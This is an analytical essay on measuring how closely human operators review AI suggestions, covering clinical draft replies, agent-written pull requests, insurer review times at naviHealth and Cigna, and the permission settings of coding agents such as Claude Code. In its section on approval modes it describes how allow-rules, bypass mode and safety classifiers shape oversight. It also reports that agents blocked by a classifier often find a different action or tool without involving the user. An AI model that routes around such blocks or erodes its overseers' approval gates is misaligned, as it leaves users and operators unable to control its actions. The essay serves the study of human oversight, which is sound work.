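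Clinicians who click "Start with Draft" may keep little of the draft. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* compared 919 sent replies with the drafts that the software had offered. Clinicians had started from the draft in 529 cases. In 302 of these, the final text matched less than 10% of the draft by BLEU-1, a measure of word overlap. The other 227 matched at least 10%. The acceptance rate is therefore 58% if it counts every reply started from a draft, or 25% if it counts only those 227.

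The 302 heavily changed replies had a median BLEU-1 score of 0.01, the same as replies that clinicians wrote from a blank page. On ROUGE-1, which also measures shared words but calculates the overlap differently, they scored 0.58, against 0.16 for the blank-page replies. These clinicians appear to have ignored the draft if judged by BLEU-1, but to have borrowed heavily from it if judged by ROUGE-1. The blank-page replies serve as a baseline because two people answering the same question will share some words by chance, and only overlap beyond that level suggests that the draft shaped the reply.

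The most common measure of editing is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turns the draft into the final text. One of the pilots used Damerau–Levenshtein distance, which counts insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps of neighbouring characters. Changing "You can stop the tablets" to "You can't stop the tablets" reverses the medical advice, but it takes only two insertions, so the distance is 2. Deleting a friendly closing paragraph of 200 characters gives a distance of 200 and leaves the advice unchanged.

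Edit distance is a reasonable estimate of typing effort, so hospitals use it to check whether drafts save work, but it is a poor estimate of judgement. In an experiment with hypothetical messages from cancer patients, Chen and colleagues found that about 7% of drafts carried a risk of severe harm or death if sent unedited. To know whether clinicians protect patients from such drafts, an investigator has to check whether they removed the dangerous sentence, however many characters that took.

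### Code completions and pull requests

Programmers began to handle AI suggestions in large numbers with tools such as GitHub Copilot, released in 2021. Copilot showed a possible continuation of the code in grey, and the programmer pressed a key to keep it or went on typing to dismiss it. The acceptance rate, the share of these completions that programmers kept, was easy to log but crude. A completion counted as rejected even if the programmer never looked at it, and as accepted even if she deleted the code a minute later.

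Coding agents have since moved the unit from a line or two to a whole pull request, a package of changes that someone proposes for a software project. A maintainer can merge it into the project, close it or leave it open. (Agents such as Claude Code also ask permission for single commands, but there the user's settings determine which requests appear at all.)

*When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) reports that maintainers merged 71.5% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests, closed 21.6% and had left 6.9% open when the researchers collected the data. Excluding the open requests would raise the merge rate to 76.8%. The mix of agents affects the merge rate far more. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), which uses a set of the same size, reports that maintainers merged 82.6% of the requests from OpenAI's Codex, 65.2% from Cursor, 59.0% from Claude Code, 53.8% from Devin and 43.0% from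 Copilot. Codex wrote almost two thirds of all the requests, and without it the overall merge rate drops from 71.5% to 50.9%.

Merge rates also vary with the kind of work. Maintainers merged 84% of documentation changes but only 55% of changes meant to improve performance. For bug fixes, *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) reports a merge rate of 42.9% for Devin, about 11 points below its overall rate. An agent that receives easier tasks will look more trustworthy, and the maintainers reviewing its work will look more compliant, even if they read the changes just as carefully.

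*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026), a study of the files that configure servers and networks, reports that maintainers merged 78.9% of 199,343 pull requests written by people. This is a better baseline than 100%, but it comes from a different set of projects, so it can't be compared directly with the 71.5%. The study compares agents with people after adjusting for the size of the change, the tool and the month, and it also compares them within the same project.

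Even a fair comparison does not isolate the maintainer's view of the code. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, fitted statistical models to 40,214 pull requests using 64 features and found that the submitter's attributes were the strongest predictors of the outcome, for human and agent requests alike. Trusting a colleague's request is often sensible, but it means a merge may reflect confidence in the submitter more than an assessment of the change.

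Some merges seem to involve no recorded assessment. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding by Duma and colleagues that 61.4% of agent-written pull requests have no record of human review, though a maintainer may still have read the code without leaving a trace. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied received more comments on average than human pull requests, which it interprets as more active review. Both findings can be true if a minority of agent pull requests get long discussions and the rest get none, so a high average number of comments doesn't show that the typical merge was reviewed.

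A programmer can also accept an agent's code on Monday and rewrite it on Thursday, much as the doctors in Seoul deleted an order and then entered it again. The merge log would record an acceptance, even though she eventually replaced the code. An investigator can catch this by measuring how many of the accepted lines remain unchanged after a set period, perhaps 30 days.

Code survival also needs careful interpretation. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites Rahman and Shihab's finding that programmers modify agent-written code less often than human-written code, but that their changes to it are more often corrections. This may be because agent code needs less work, or because nobody looks at it until it breaks. The paper also cites evidence that 22.7% of the agent-introduced problems found by automated code checks were still in the latest version of the projects, so some surviving code is faulty.

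### When managers set the rate

The measurements so far assume that the operator is free to accept or override. An employer can remove that freedom without changing her formal authority, by setting a target for how often she may disagree.

The best-documented allegation concerns naviHealth, a company that manages care after hospital stays for Medicare Advantage insurers. UnitedHealth Group, the largest of these insurers, bought it in 2020. naviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how many days a patient will need in a nursing home by comparing her with six million others in a database. The company's case managers follow the patient's progress and either support a longer stay or recommend that the insurer stop paying. A naviHealth physician makes the final decision on any denial.

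Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news outlet STAT, obtained internal documents with performance goals for case managers. In 2022 the goal was to keep patients' stays within 3% of the days the algorithm predicted, and in 2023 it became less than 1%. naviHealth measured the difference across all of a case manager's patients. If the algorithm allotted ten patients 100 days in total, they could stay no more than 101 days, so if one patient needed nine extra days, the other nine had to leave a total of eight days early. The target applied whether the algorithm's predictions were good or bad.

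Former case managers told STAT that they could be disciplined and possibly fired for missing the target. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said that naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including this one, and for filing documents late. She and others said that when case managers dared to request a longer stay, most of the requests failed. Even so, case managers did not always meet the target. According to one internal presentation, they met it early in 2023 but drifted above it in the summer.

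UnitedHealth said that it neither uses the tool to deny care nor gives staff incentives to do so, and that medical directors make adverse decisions using Medicare's coverage criteria. A naviHealth spokesperson said that the 1% target was based on company-wide data, was one of several performance measures, and did not apply to individual patients' care. In a later court filing, *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group added that its care coordinators may approve care but may not deny it, and that about 122 medical directors review the cases that might end in denial.

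This reply may accurately describe the physicians' formal authority, but it does not show how much their decisions depended on their own judgement. STAT also reported that a naviHealth supervisor, answering complaints about one physician, told staff that the reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager said the company was unaware of such complaints and trains its physicians to read every document. The evidence on each side is mostly selected documents and statements from interested people, and no published figure gives the share of cases in which a physician departed from the prediction.

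A court may eventually obtain one. The family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man, and other patients sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. The judge has narrowed the case to contract claims, so it depends on whether the insurer kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In their *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that they paid premiums for a review they did not receive, and they seek the difference in price.

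The complaint's most quoted figure, a 90% error rate for the algorithm, is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and according to the complaint only about 0.2% of patients appealed (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*). Like the reversal rate that KFF reported for all Medicare Advantage insurers, this figure can't be applied to the denials that nobody appealed.

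The case is still far from a verdict. According to the court's minutes in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al. v. UnitedHealth Group Inc* (2026), the magistrate judge allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence on 1 September 2026 and moved the deadline for the plaintiffs' expert evidence to 14 October. UnitedHealth filed its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) three days later. An earlier schedule, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for the plaintiffs' request to represent all affected patients and an expected trial-ready date of around 6 December 2027. Those dates may slip, since the judge also told the parties to propose extensions.

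The plaintiffs have already won access to some of the relevant evidence. *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes an order of 9 March 2026 that allowed broad discovery into the insurer's AI-driven claims process. Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that the judge excluded the algorithm's source code but held that records from before 2019 could serve as circumstantial evidence. She noted a Senate investigation's finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict.

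Comparing stays before and after naviHealth took over can't separate the algorithm's effect from that of everything else that changed. Tightening the target from 3% to 1% would make a better test, because the algorithm and the company were already in place. If stays moved closer to the predictions in 2023 and the patients were similar, the tighter target is a likely cause. Investigators in any organisation can look for a similar change in targets, and should ask for performance goals, bonus rules and training documents before drawing conclusions from an acceptance rate.

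## Timing the review

Time stamps can sometimes show that an operator accepted a suggestion too quickly to have really reviewed it. A longer interval doesn't prove that she reviewed it, because the file may have been open while she did something else.

### Waiting time and looking time

Many published "review times" mostly measure waiting. GitHub's *Add review cycles and time to adoption phases in the usage API* (2026) describes a figure for the time from a pull request's creation to its first review. If a programmer submits a pull request at 5 pm and a colleague approves it at 9 the next morning after a ten-second glance, the figure is 16 hours. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of a financial technology startup, notes that developers may open a pull request before the code is ready, so the interval can also include time spent writing it.

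Meta (2022) separately tracks how long each of its programmers' changes waits for a reviewer to act ("Time In Review") and the total time reviewers spend looking at it ("Eyeball Time"). Meta wanted shorter waits but worried that pressure for speed would encourage rubber-stamping, which would show up as a fall in Eyeball Time.

Hospital software keeps logs detailed enough to measure how long a doctor looks at a message. Amroze, Field and colleagues (2019), in *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs*, tracked 799 messages that warned 75 primary care doctors about the medicines of recently discharged patients. To learn which log entries belonged to the messages, a physician opened test messages about invented patients, and a data manager searched the logs for the resulting entries. The researchers could then see when a doctor opened a message, how long it stayed on the screen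 and which parts of the patient's record the doctor visited in the next five minutes.

They could track 616 messages this way. In 208 cases the doctor went straight to the patient's record, and spent a median of 64 seconds on the message and the record together. In the other cases the message stayed on the screen for a median of 15 seconds. The means were much higher, at 106 and 26 seconds, because of a few long openings.

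The length of the observation window also matters. When the researchers extended it to the end of the following day and included messages that a colleague had opened first, they found that doctors had acted on another 330 of the 799. An investigator who stopped observing after five minutes would have missed most of the follow-up. But "acting" included looking at any part of the patient's record, possibly for an unrelated reason.

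Even a detailed log needs some correction before its times mean much:

- **Idle time.** A file can stay open while the operator makes coffee. The investigator can subtract long gaps without scrolling, typing or clicking, but people also sit still when they read, so the cut-off has to be longer than it takes to read one full screen.
- **Scrolling.** If the operator never moved past the first page of a ten-page file, she did not read the other nine, however long the file was open.
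- **Batch approval.** If fifty approvals have the same time stamp, the investigator should divide the time since the previous action by fifty. Otherwise one approval appears to have taken a while and the other 49 no time at all.

### The reading-time floor

The reading-time floor is the shortest time in which an operator could read what the decision requires her to read:

floor = words to read ÷ fastest plausible reading speed

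Adults read roughly 250 words a minute. Suppose each file in the benefits office has ten pages of 400 words. Reading one takes 16 minutes, or 8 minutes at double speed. The clerk who handles sixty files in an eight-hour day has only 8 minutes for each, even if she takes no breaks and needs no time to think. The investigator can therefore tell from the caseload alone that she skims at best.

The floor should be low, because the investigator will use it to argue that a real review was impossible. A recommended pace is usually too slow to serve as the floor. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites studies suggesting that programmers should not review code faster than 200 lines an hour. At that pace a 90-line change takes 27 minutes, but someone who spent ten minutes on it may have read every line. One second per line, or 90 seconds for the whole change, would be a safer floor.

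The useful statistic is then the share of decisions below the floor, which an average can hide. Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, studied an alert at a Singapore hospital that prompted doctors to consider whether a patient still needed a urinary catheter. The alert appeared 66,049 times, and doctors dismissed it 91.2% of the time.

| Time from appearance to dismissal | Share of all alerts |
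|---|---|
| Under 1 second | 13.2% |
| Under 2 seconds | 56.8% |
| Under 3 seconds | 72.5% |

The guideline in the alert is 18 words long and takes about four seconds to read. Wang and colleagues treated dismissals in under one second as probably automatic and used the other two cut-offs to check that their results held.

But four seconds would be too high a minimum for most of these alerts. Doctors took 5.9 seconds on average the first time they saw the alert, enough to read it, and 2.4 seconds the 60th time, when they knew the text. Dismissing the alert only postponed the question, because the alert came back whenever the doctor reopened the patient's record. A doctor who had considered the catheter that morning could sensibly close the alert in two seconds. Still, response times were similar from interns to senior specialists, so medical experience does not seem to explain the speed.

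### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The best-known figure on review time comes from Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna process called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"), in which software checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is on Cigna's list of accepted reasons for the test or treatment. If it isn't, a company doctor signs a denial. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

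That is about 100 working hours. At four minutes per claim, the doctors would have needed 20,000 hours, or about 60 people working full time for the two months. Cigna listed four minutes for a different kind of case, requests to approve treatment in advance, and a claim for a cheap test may need less. But even 30 seconds per claim would have taken 2,500 hours.

Caseloads also suggest that reviews were short, even without timing data. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Those months had 41 weekdays, so if she had done nothing else for eight hours on each of them, she would have had just under ten seconds per claim.

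An average of 1.2 seconds could include some careful reviews. If the doctors had spent five minutes on each of 1,000 claims and a fifth of a second on each of the other 299,000, the average would have been the same. ProPublica did not publish the distribution, but a former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time", or a fifth of a second per claim, which matches the faster reviews in this example.

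The minimum review time depends on what the doctors were supposed to read. Former employees said the doctors saw no patient records. If they only had to compare two codes, a second or two might have been enough, but the software had already compared them, and nobody compares fifty pairs in ten seconds. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team developed the process, told the reporters that the claims were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that".

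Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a later statement, Cigna (2023) said that PxDx is "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm" but software that matches codes, and that it speeds up payments to doctors. The company also said that the process does not deny anyone care because it takes place after treatment, and that it covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. According to Cigna, the process pays the vast majority of claims automatically, and its denials make up less than 1% of all the company's claims.

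These points matter for how much harm the process could do, but they don't show how long the doctors spent, and the statement gives no figure for that. The measurement is the same whether or not the software counts as AI, since the doctor receives a recommendation and signs it in both cases.

### Time targets at Cigna

Cigna also timed its medical directors on other work. Nurses prepared cases, often with a recommendation to deny payment, and a doctor then decided them (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024, *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*). The doctor was in the same position as someone reviewing an AI's recommendation, except that the recommendation came from a nurse.

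Cigna's monthly dashboard, shared with more than 70 of these doctors, gave each type of case a "handle time". In early 2022 it was four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance, four and a half for a hospital discharge decision, and two to five for most drug requests. Cigna said these were the average times its doctors took. Debby Day, who worked there until 2022, said they were the maximum times doctors should take.

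The dashboard also gave each doctor a score. Cigna would not explain how it calculated the score, but the reporters found a formula that reproduced it for 87% of the doctors:

score = total handle time of the cases completed ÷ hours worked

In late 2020 Cigna put Day on an improvement plan that required a score of at least 70% and warned that she could lose her job. For a doctor who handled only advance requests, 70% means an average of 5.7 minutes per case. Day said she was slow because she corrected errors in the nurses' files. One request for a newborn's epilepsy evaluation named the mother as the patient. In another case, a nurse had recommended refusing an ultrasound of the neck when the injury was to the hip. The formula credits a doctor with the same four minutes whether she finds an error like these or signs without looking.

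Cigna called Day a disgruntled former employee. It said it does not allow medical directors to rubber-stamp nurses' recommendations. It also said the dashboard mainly helped it plan staffing, though managers might use the figure as "one data point" when a doctor differed greatly from her peers. Cigna denied that pay depended on handle times, but in a 2019 email Day's manager had named transaction volume as one factor in raises and bonuses.

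The two sides also disagreed about which decisions were faster. Day and another former medical director said that denials were faster, because nurses supplied wording that doctors could paste. Cigna said that approvals were faster, because denials required a closer look at the records. An investigator could settle this by comparing the distributions of logged times for approvals and denials of the same type, and checking whether the doctors opened the patient's records before denying.

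### How long developers spend checking AI-written code

Screen recordings measure looking time more directly than logs do. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that used them, run in early 2025 by METR, a research organisation that studies what AI systems can do. In the trial, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Staff labelled 143 hours of recordings by hand, at a resolution of about ten seconds, with categories such as writing code, waiting for the AI, reviewing its output and idling.

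On the 44 AI-allowed tasks with usable recordings, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. That is about eleven minutes of a two-hour task, the average length in the trial. Three quarters of the developers said they read every line of AI-generated code. The 9% figure is not enough to confirm or refute this, since the reading time needed depends on how much code the AI produced. The figure may also leave out some checking, because testing and debugging were counted separately.

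The trial's main result was that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, although the developers estimated afterwards that AI had made them 20% faster. The 19% figure comes from developers' own reports of how long each task took, so they could apparently track their time and still misjudge how AI affected it. An investigator should therefore be wary of asking operators how much time a system saves them, or how much longer a case would have taken without it.

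METR repeated the experiment from August 2025 with 57 developers and over 800 tasks, and the results shifted towards a speedup. METR (2026) estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for returning developers (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for new ones (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and the true speedup probably larger, because many developers now refuse to work without AI or withhold the tasks where it would help most. Some also struggled to report their time because they worked on something else while an agent ran.

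That last problem affects any attempt to time the review of an agent's work. METR (2026) instead estimated the working time of seven of its technical staff from the messages they typed to the coding agent Claude Code. But people type nothing while they read code, and messages that one agent session sends to another can look as if a person typed them. Surveys avoid these difficulties but again depend on self-reports. The 349 technical workers whom METR (2026) surveyed reported a median threefold speedup, which METR warns may be too high.

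### How long pull requests wait

Data on pull requests cover far more reviews, but they mostly measure waiting, and the findings seem to conflict. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that agent-written pull requests merge several times faster than human ones. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* also reports faster merges in every quarter studied, though with a negligible effect size. Yet in LinearB's *AI in software development* (2026), which draws on 8.1 million pull requests, the 75th-percentile wait for a reviewer to start was 17.6 hours for agent-written requests and 3.4 hours for unassisted ones. Once a reviewer started, the agent-written ones went through faster.

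Both results can be true. Agarwal and colleagues found that 40.1% of agent-written pull requests were examined only by the developer who had invoked the agent, and that developer doesn't have to wait for anyone. Requests that need a colleague's attention wait in a queue. Time to merge also covers only merged requests, and LinearB, which sells tools for measuring software teams, reports that 32.7% of AI pull requests merge within 30 days.

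A longer review time can accompany less scrutiny. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agent-written pull requests over seven months in 2025. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the median time from a request's opening to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, while the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the reviewers' earliest and latest reviews. Yu and colleagues conclude that requests waited longer in the queue and reviewers spent less time inspecting them. Fewer comments could also mean that the agents' code had improved, which the study could not measure.

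Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash*, another vendor's report, covers 22,000 developers and finds that median review time increased about fivefold with high AI adoption. Faros compared each team's quarters of lowest and highest adoption, so the increase also reflects anything else that changed in between. The size of pull requests, for example, grew by 51%.

The amount of code provides a check that does not depend on measured review times. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that lines per change rose by 105.9% in a year and changes per developer by 51%, which together imply about three times as much code per developer. If people still had to read all of it and the minimum reading time per line stayed the same, each would need about three times as long. Meta instead lets software approve some low-risk changes without a human reviewer. An investigator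 has to remove those changes before calculating review times, since they would make people look faster than they are.

The "first review" in a log may not involve a person. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 57.6% of the agent-written pull requests with any recorded review had been reviewed only by other agents. Reviewers may also run code on their own computers, which the log does not record, and they seem to do this more with AI-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) asked 239 reviewers to rank eight activities by the time they take. Running or exploring the code moved up from an average rank of 5.98 for human-written pull requests to 4.91 for AI-written ones. A measure like Eyeball Time would miss that work if it counted only the time a change was on the reviewer's screen.

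### Short expert reviews, long deferential ones

A short review can be competent. A radiologist may recognise a harmless pattern at once, and a programmer who watched an agent write the code has already read much of it before the pull request arrives. The investigator should therefore look for earlier work on the same case before applying the floor, and calculate the floor only from material new to the operator.

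An operator can spend a long time on a review and still defer to the AI. If she reads the contradicting evidence and follows wrong advice anyway, her log will show the right pages open for a reasonable time. A long review can also mean that she was confused, tired or interrupted.

Operators who know the minimum review time can wait it out. If the benefits office flags every decision made in under eight minutes, the clerk can open a file, answer her email and sign after eight and a half. This will be visible in the distribution of review times, with many decisions just above the limit and few just below it. Often the operator will not have scrolled between opening the file and signing. A maximum time, which is how Day understood Cigna's handle times, instead encourages operators to stop reading before they have finished.

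Review times that vary sensibly from case to case are harder to fake. A clerk who reads her files will usually spend longer on a forty-page file than a four-page one, and longer when the documents contradict each other. If she spends the same time on both, she is probably not reading the long ones, even if her average is well above the floor. The investigator can also check whether review times shrink towards the end of a shift, which may indicate falling vigilance.

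## Reading the approval settings of coding agents

Coding agents often act without a review that could be timed, because the user's settings determine which actions need her approval first. An investigator can read these settings directly and use them with the log to calculate the reach of the user's approval, which is the share of the agent's actions that she sees before they happen.

### Where the user can step in

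A coding agent combines a language model with an ordinary program that carries out the model's instructions. The user types a request, for example to fix a login page that rejects valid passwords. The program passes the request to the model, which replies with an action, such as reading a file, editing it or running a command. The program performs the action and returns the result, and the model replies with the next action. This repeats until the agent finishes or asks a question, or the user interrupts it.

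A turn is one stretch of an agent's work. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the median turn in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lasts about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

The model can act on the computer only through the program, so the program can hold back any action until the user agrees. Her settings tell it when to do so. Approving single commands is one of five points at which she can decide something:

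| Level | What the user decides | Trace in the log |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal** | What the agent should achieve | The request she typed |
| **Plan** | Whether the proposed approach is right, before the agent changes anything | A plan she accepted or rejected |
| **Command** | Whether one action may go ahead | A permission prompt she approved or rejected |
| **Interruption** | Whether to stop the agent in the middle of its work | A turn she cut short |
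| **Finished change** | Whether to keep the result | Code she merged or threw away |

In Baum and Laux's terms, a permission prompt is a gate, because the command doesn't run until the operator agrees. Interruption is a switch, because the agent carries on unless she stops it. Her power to interrupt therefore depends on watching, understanding what she sees and reacting in time. She may not be able to stop a command that deletes a folder, which can finish in under a second.

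### From asking every time to never asking

At the strictest setting, the agent shows a permission prompt before each action. The user can approve it, reject it or click "don't ask again", which gives the agent standing permission.

An allow-rule is a standing permission that the operator writes into the settings. It names a type of command that the program may run without asking. The operator gives up little control with a rule that covers only the project's tests, but nearly all of it with a rule that covers every command beginning with "python", because a Python program can delete files, send data elsewhere or start other programs.

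Full auto-approve removes all approval prompts. In Claude Code, this is "bypass permissions" mode, where the user can still interrupt the agent or reject its finished work.

In a fourth arrangement, a model called a classifier judges whether each action is acceptable or risky, in place of the user. Cursor, the company behind a competing coding tool, offers such a mode, called Auto-review. Many commands skip the classifier because allow-rules or a sealed-off test environment already cover them. The classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it checks, and the agent then often finds a narrower action or a different tool without involving the user. Only about 7% of conversations in this mode interrupt the user at all.

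These settings change what an approval rate means. Allow-rules may let most actions through unseen, so the investigator has to multiply the override rate by the reach, as in the benefits office. A session on full auto-approve has no prompts and therefore no override rate, so an average over all prompts leaves out the sessions in which the user had the least control.

### Experienced users auto-approve more and interrupt more

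Anthropic's February 2026 study compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience, all of whom had signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also increased, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users.

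One reading is that users give up control as they get used to the tool. Someone who approves each command has a chance to stop a bad one before it runs. The most experienced users give up that chance in two out of five sessions, and interrupting the agent can't undo a command that has finished.

Anthropic interprets the figures as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users rarely need to interrupt because they can reject an action at the prompt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters", and requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily adding safety.

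The correct reading depends on whether experienced users watch the agent while it works. The rise from 5% to 9% is some evidence that they do, but there are several reasons to doubt how strong that evidence is.

First, a turn is not a fixed amount of work. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a request from a novice set off about five actions and a request from an expert about twelve. If turns grew in the same way with experience, new users would interrupt once per 100 actions and experienced users 0.75 times. Interruptions per action would then have fallen by a quarter, even though interruptions per turn nearly doubled. This is only an illustration, because the figures of five and twelve compare people by their skill at a particular task, not by how many sessions they had run.

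People also interrupt for reasons that have little to do with oversight. Claude itself sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the user interrupted because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. In 7%, the user had enough help to go on alone, and in another 7% the user wanted to take the next step personally. If the 32% applies to experienced users too, they interrupt to supply context or corrections in about 3% of turns.

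Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input no matter how closely anyone is watching. They are an unusual group. A person who signed up in late September and reached 750 sessions before the study appeared in February must have run about five a day. Users who disliked or distrusted the tool had probably left long before reaching that many.

Among Anthropic's own employees, by contrast, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled. Better output needs fewer corrections, so a rise or fall in interventions does not prove that people are paying more or less attention.

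An investigator with access to the logs could test the two readings more directly by measuring the interruption rate within auto-approved sessions alone. The published curves average over all sessions at a given level of experience, so the extra interruptions could come partly from sessions in which the user still approved commands by hand. The timing of the interruptions would also help. A user who stops the agent seconds after it edits the wrong file was watching it work, while one who usually returns after twenty minutes and then tells it to start again was judging results.

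### When the agent asks

Users make some of their decisions because the agent stops and asks them to. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and Anthropic found that these questions increased faster with complexity than users' interruptions did. Claude Code most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35% of stops. Only 11% were to get approval or confirmation before acting.

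These questions give the user real decisions, and without them she might never have learned she had a choice. But the agent chose when to ask and which options to offer. A log that records the decision as hers won't show any approach the agent left off the list. The clerk's screen in the benefits office may limit choices in the same way, by offering only "grant" and "refuse".

Anthropic also sells companies direct access to its models, which they use to build their own agents. For these agents, Anthropic can see individual actions but not whole sessions. Claude rated 87% of actions on the simplest tasks as having some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Both numbers are upper limits, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none.

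About 8,000 of the 998,481 sampled actions (0.8%) appeared irreversible, for example sending an email to a customer. Interruptions are most likely to come too late for these actions, so an investigator should ignore interruption rates for them and find out whether the agent needed human approval before acting.

### What users approve and what they reject

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company reported 93% in March. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex, but adds that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

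As with the clerk's acceptance rate, we can't tell from the 97% alone which explanation is right. The rise since March is more interesting, because other developments should have pushed the rate down. Users had been writing allow-rules for routine commands, so more of the remaining prompts should have been for questionable ones, and the most trusting users had switched the prompts off. The rate rose anyway, which suggests that the agent had improved or that users' habit of approving had grown stronger, unless Anthropic counted differently the second time.

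Users rejected 39% of plans, thirteen times the rate for commands, so they are evidently not passive in general. But this doesn't show that they review plans thirteen times as carefully. A plan contains many choices, so there is more to object to, and a rejection may only mean that the user wants a revision. A single command usually does what it is meant to do, and the user may not know enough to fault it.

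Splitting the log by something that should matter to a careful operator worked for drug alerts, and it would work here too. If users reject commands that delete files or send data out of the company far more often than commands that list a folder's contents, they are reading the prompts. In Anthropic's own test, most of 1,053 paid testers approved a planted dangerous command, which suggests that many users are not reading them.

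The settings themselves show how many users have stopped relying on prompts:

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Active command-line users with an allow-rule they wrote themselves (June 2026) | 49.5% |
| Users who have bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that start with permission checks bypassed | 25% |

The share of users with a handmade rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules are broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow a whole programming language such as Python, which it considers practically equivalent. It isn't entirely clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who wrote a rule. They add up to 48%, just below the 49.5% of users with a handmade rule, which suggests they are percentages of all users. If so, nearly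 everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that allows almost anything.

The 25% can't be compared directly with the 20% to 40% from February. The 25% is based on the mode in which a session begins, which a user can change at any time. The February figures are based on sessions that ran on full auto-approve, broken down by users' experience. An investigator should record the time of every mode change, since a session that starts in a strict mode may run for its last two hours without requiring approval.

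### A new default

From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and Team subscriptions start in auto mode. In this mode, a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. Enterprise customers had to turn the mode on themselves at first, though Anthropic planned to make it their default too. In October, the company announced the same default for most of its Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

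Auto mode's effect on a user's control depends on how she worked before. It removes human approval for someone who approved every command, but adds a software check for someone who bypassed all checks. It is also stricter than many custom settings, because it ignores allow-rules broad enough to run arbitrary code.

But the new default applies only to users who hadn't set their own, though the others may get a one-time invitation to switch. Someone who had set Claude Code to bypass all checks can continue to do so, while someone who had never changed the settings, and so still received prompts, moves to auto mode.

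Anthropic's data support its own product decision. The company sells the agent, benefits if people find it less tiresome to use, and chose which comparisons to run. It reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, and that users of the mode on Team and Enterprise plans produce about 25% more pull requests. Those users chose the mode, so they may have been more productive anyway. The safety comparison is with people who click through frequent prompts, so it does not measure how well they would do if the agent asked them only three times a day, about commands that could cause serious damage.

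The vendor's claim that frequent prompts produce reflexive approval has independent support. Prescribers at the Alabama hospital dismissed 98.9% of drug-allergy alerts, whatever the alert was about. If coding prompts work the same way, removing them typically takes away little real control. The user loses the chance to catch the rare command that matters, but that chance may already have been small. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

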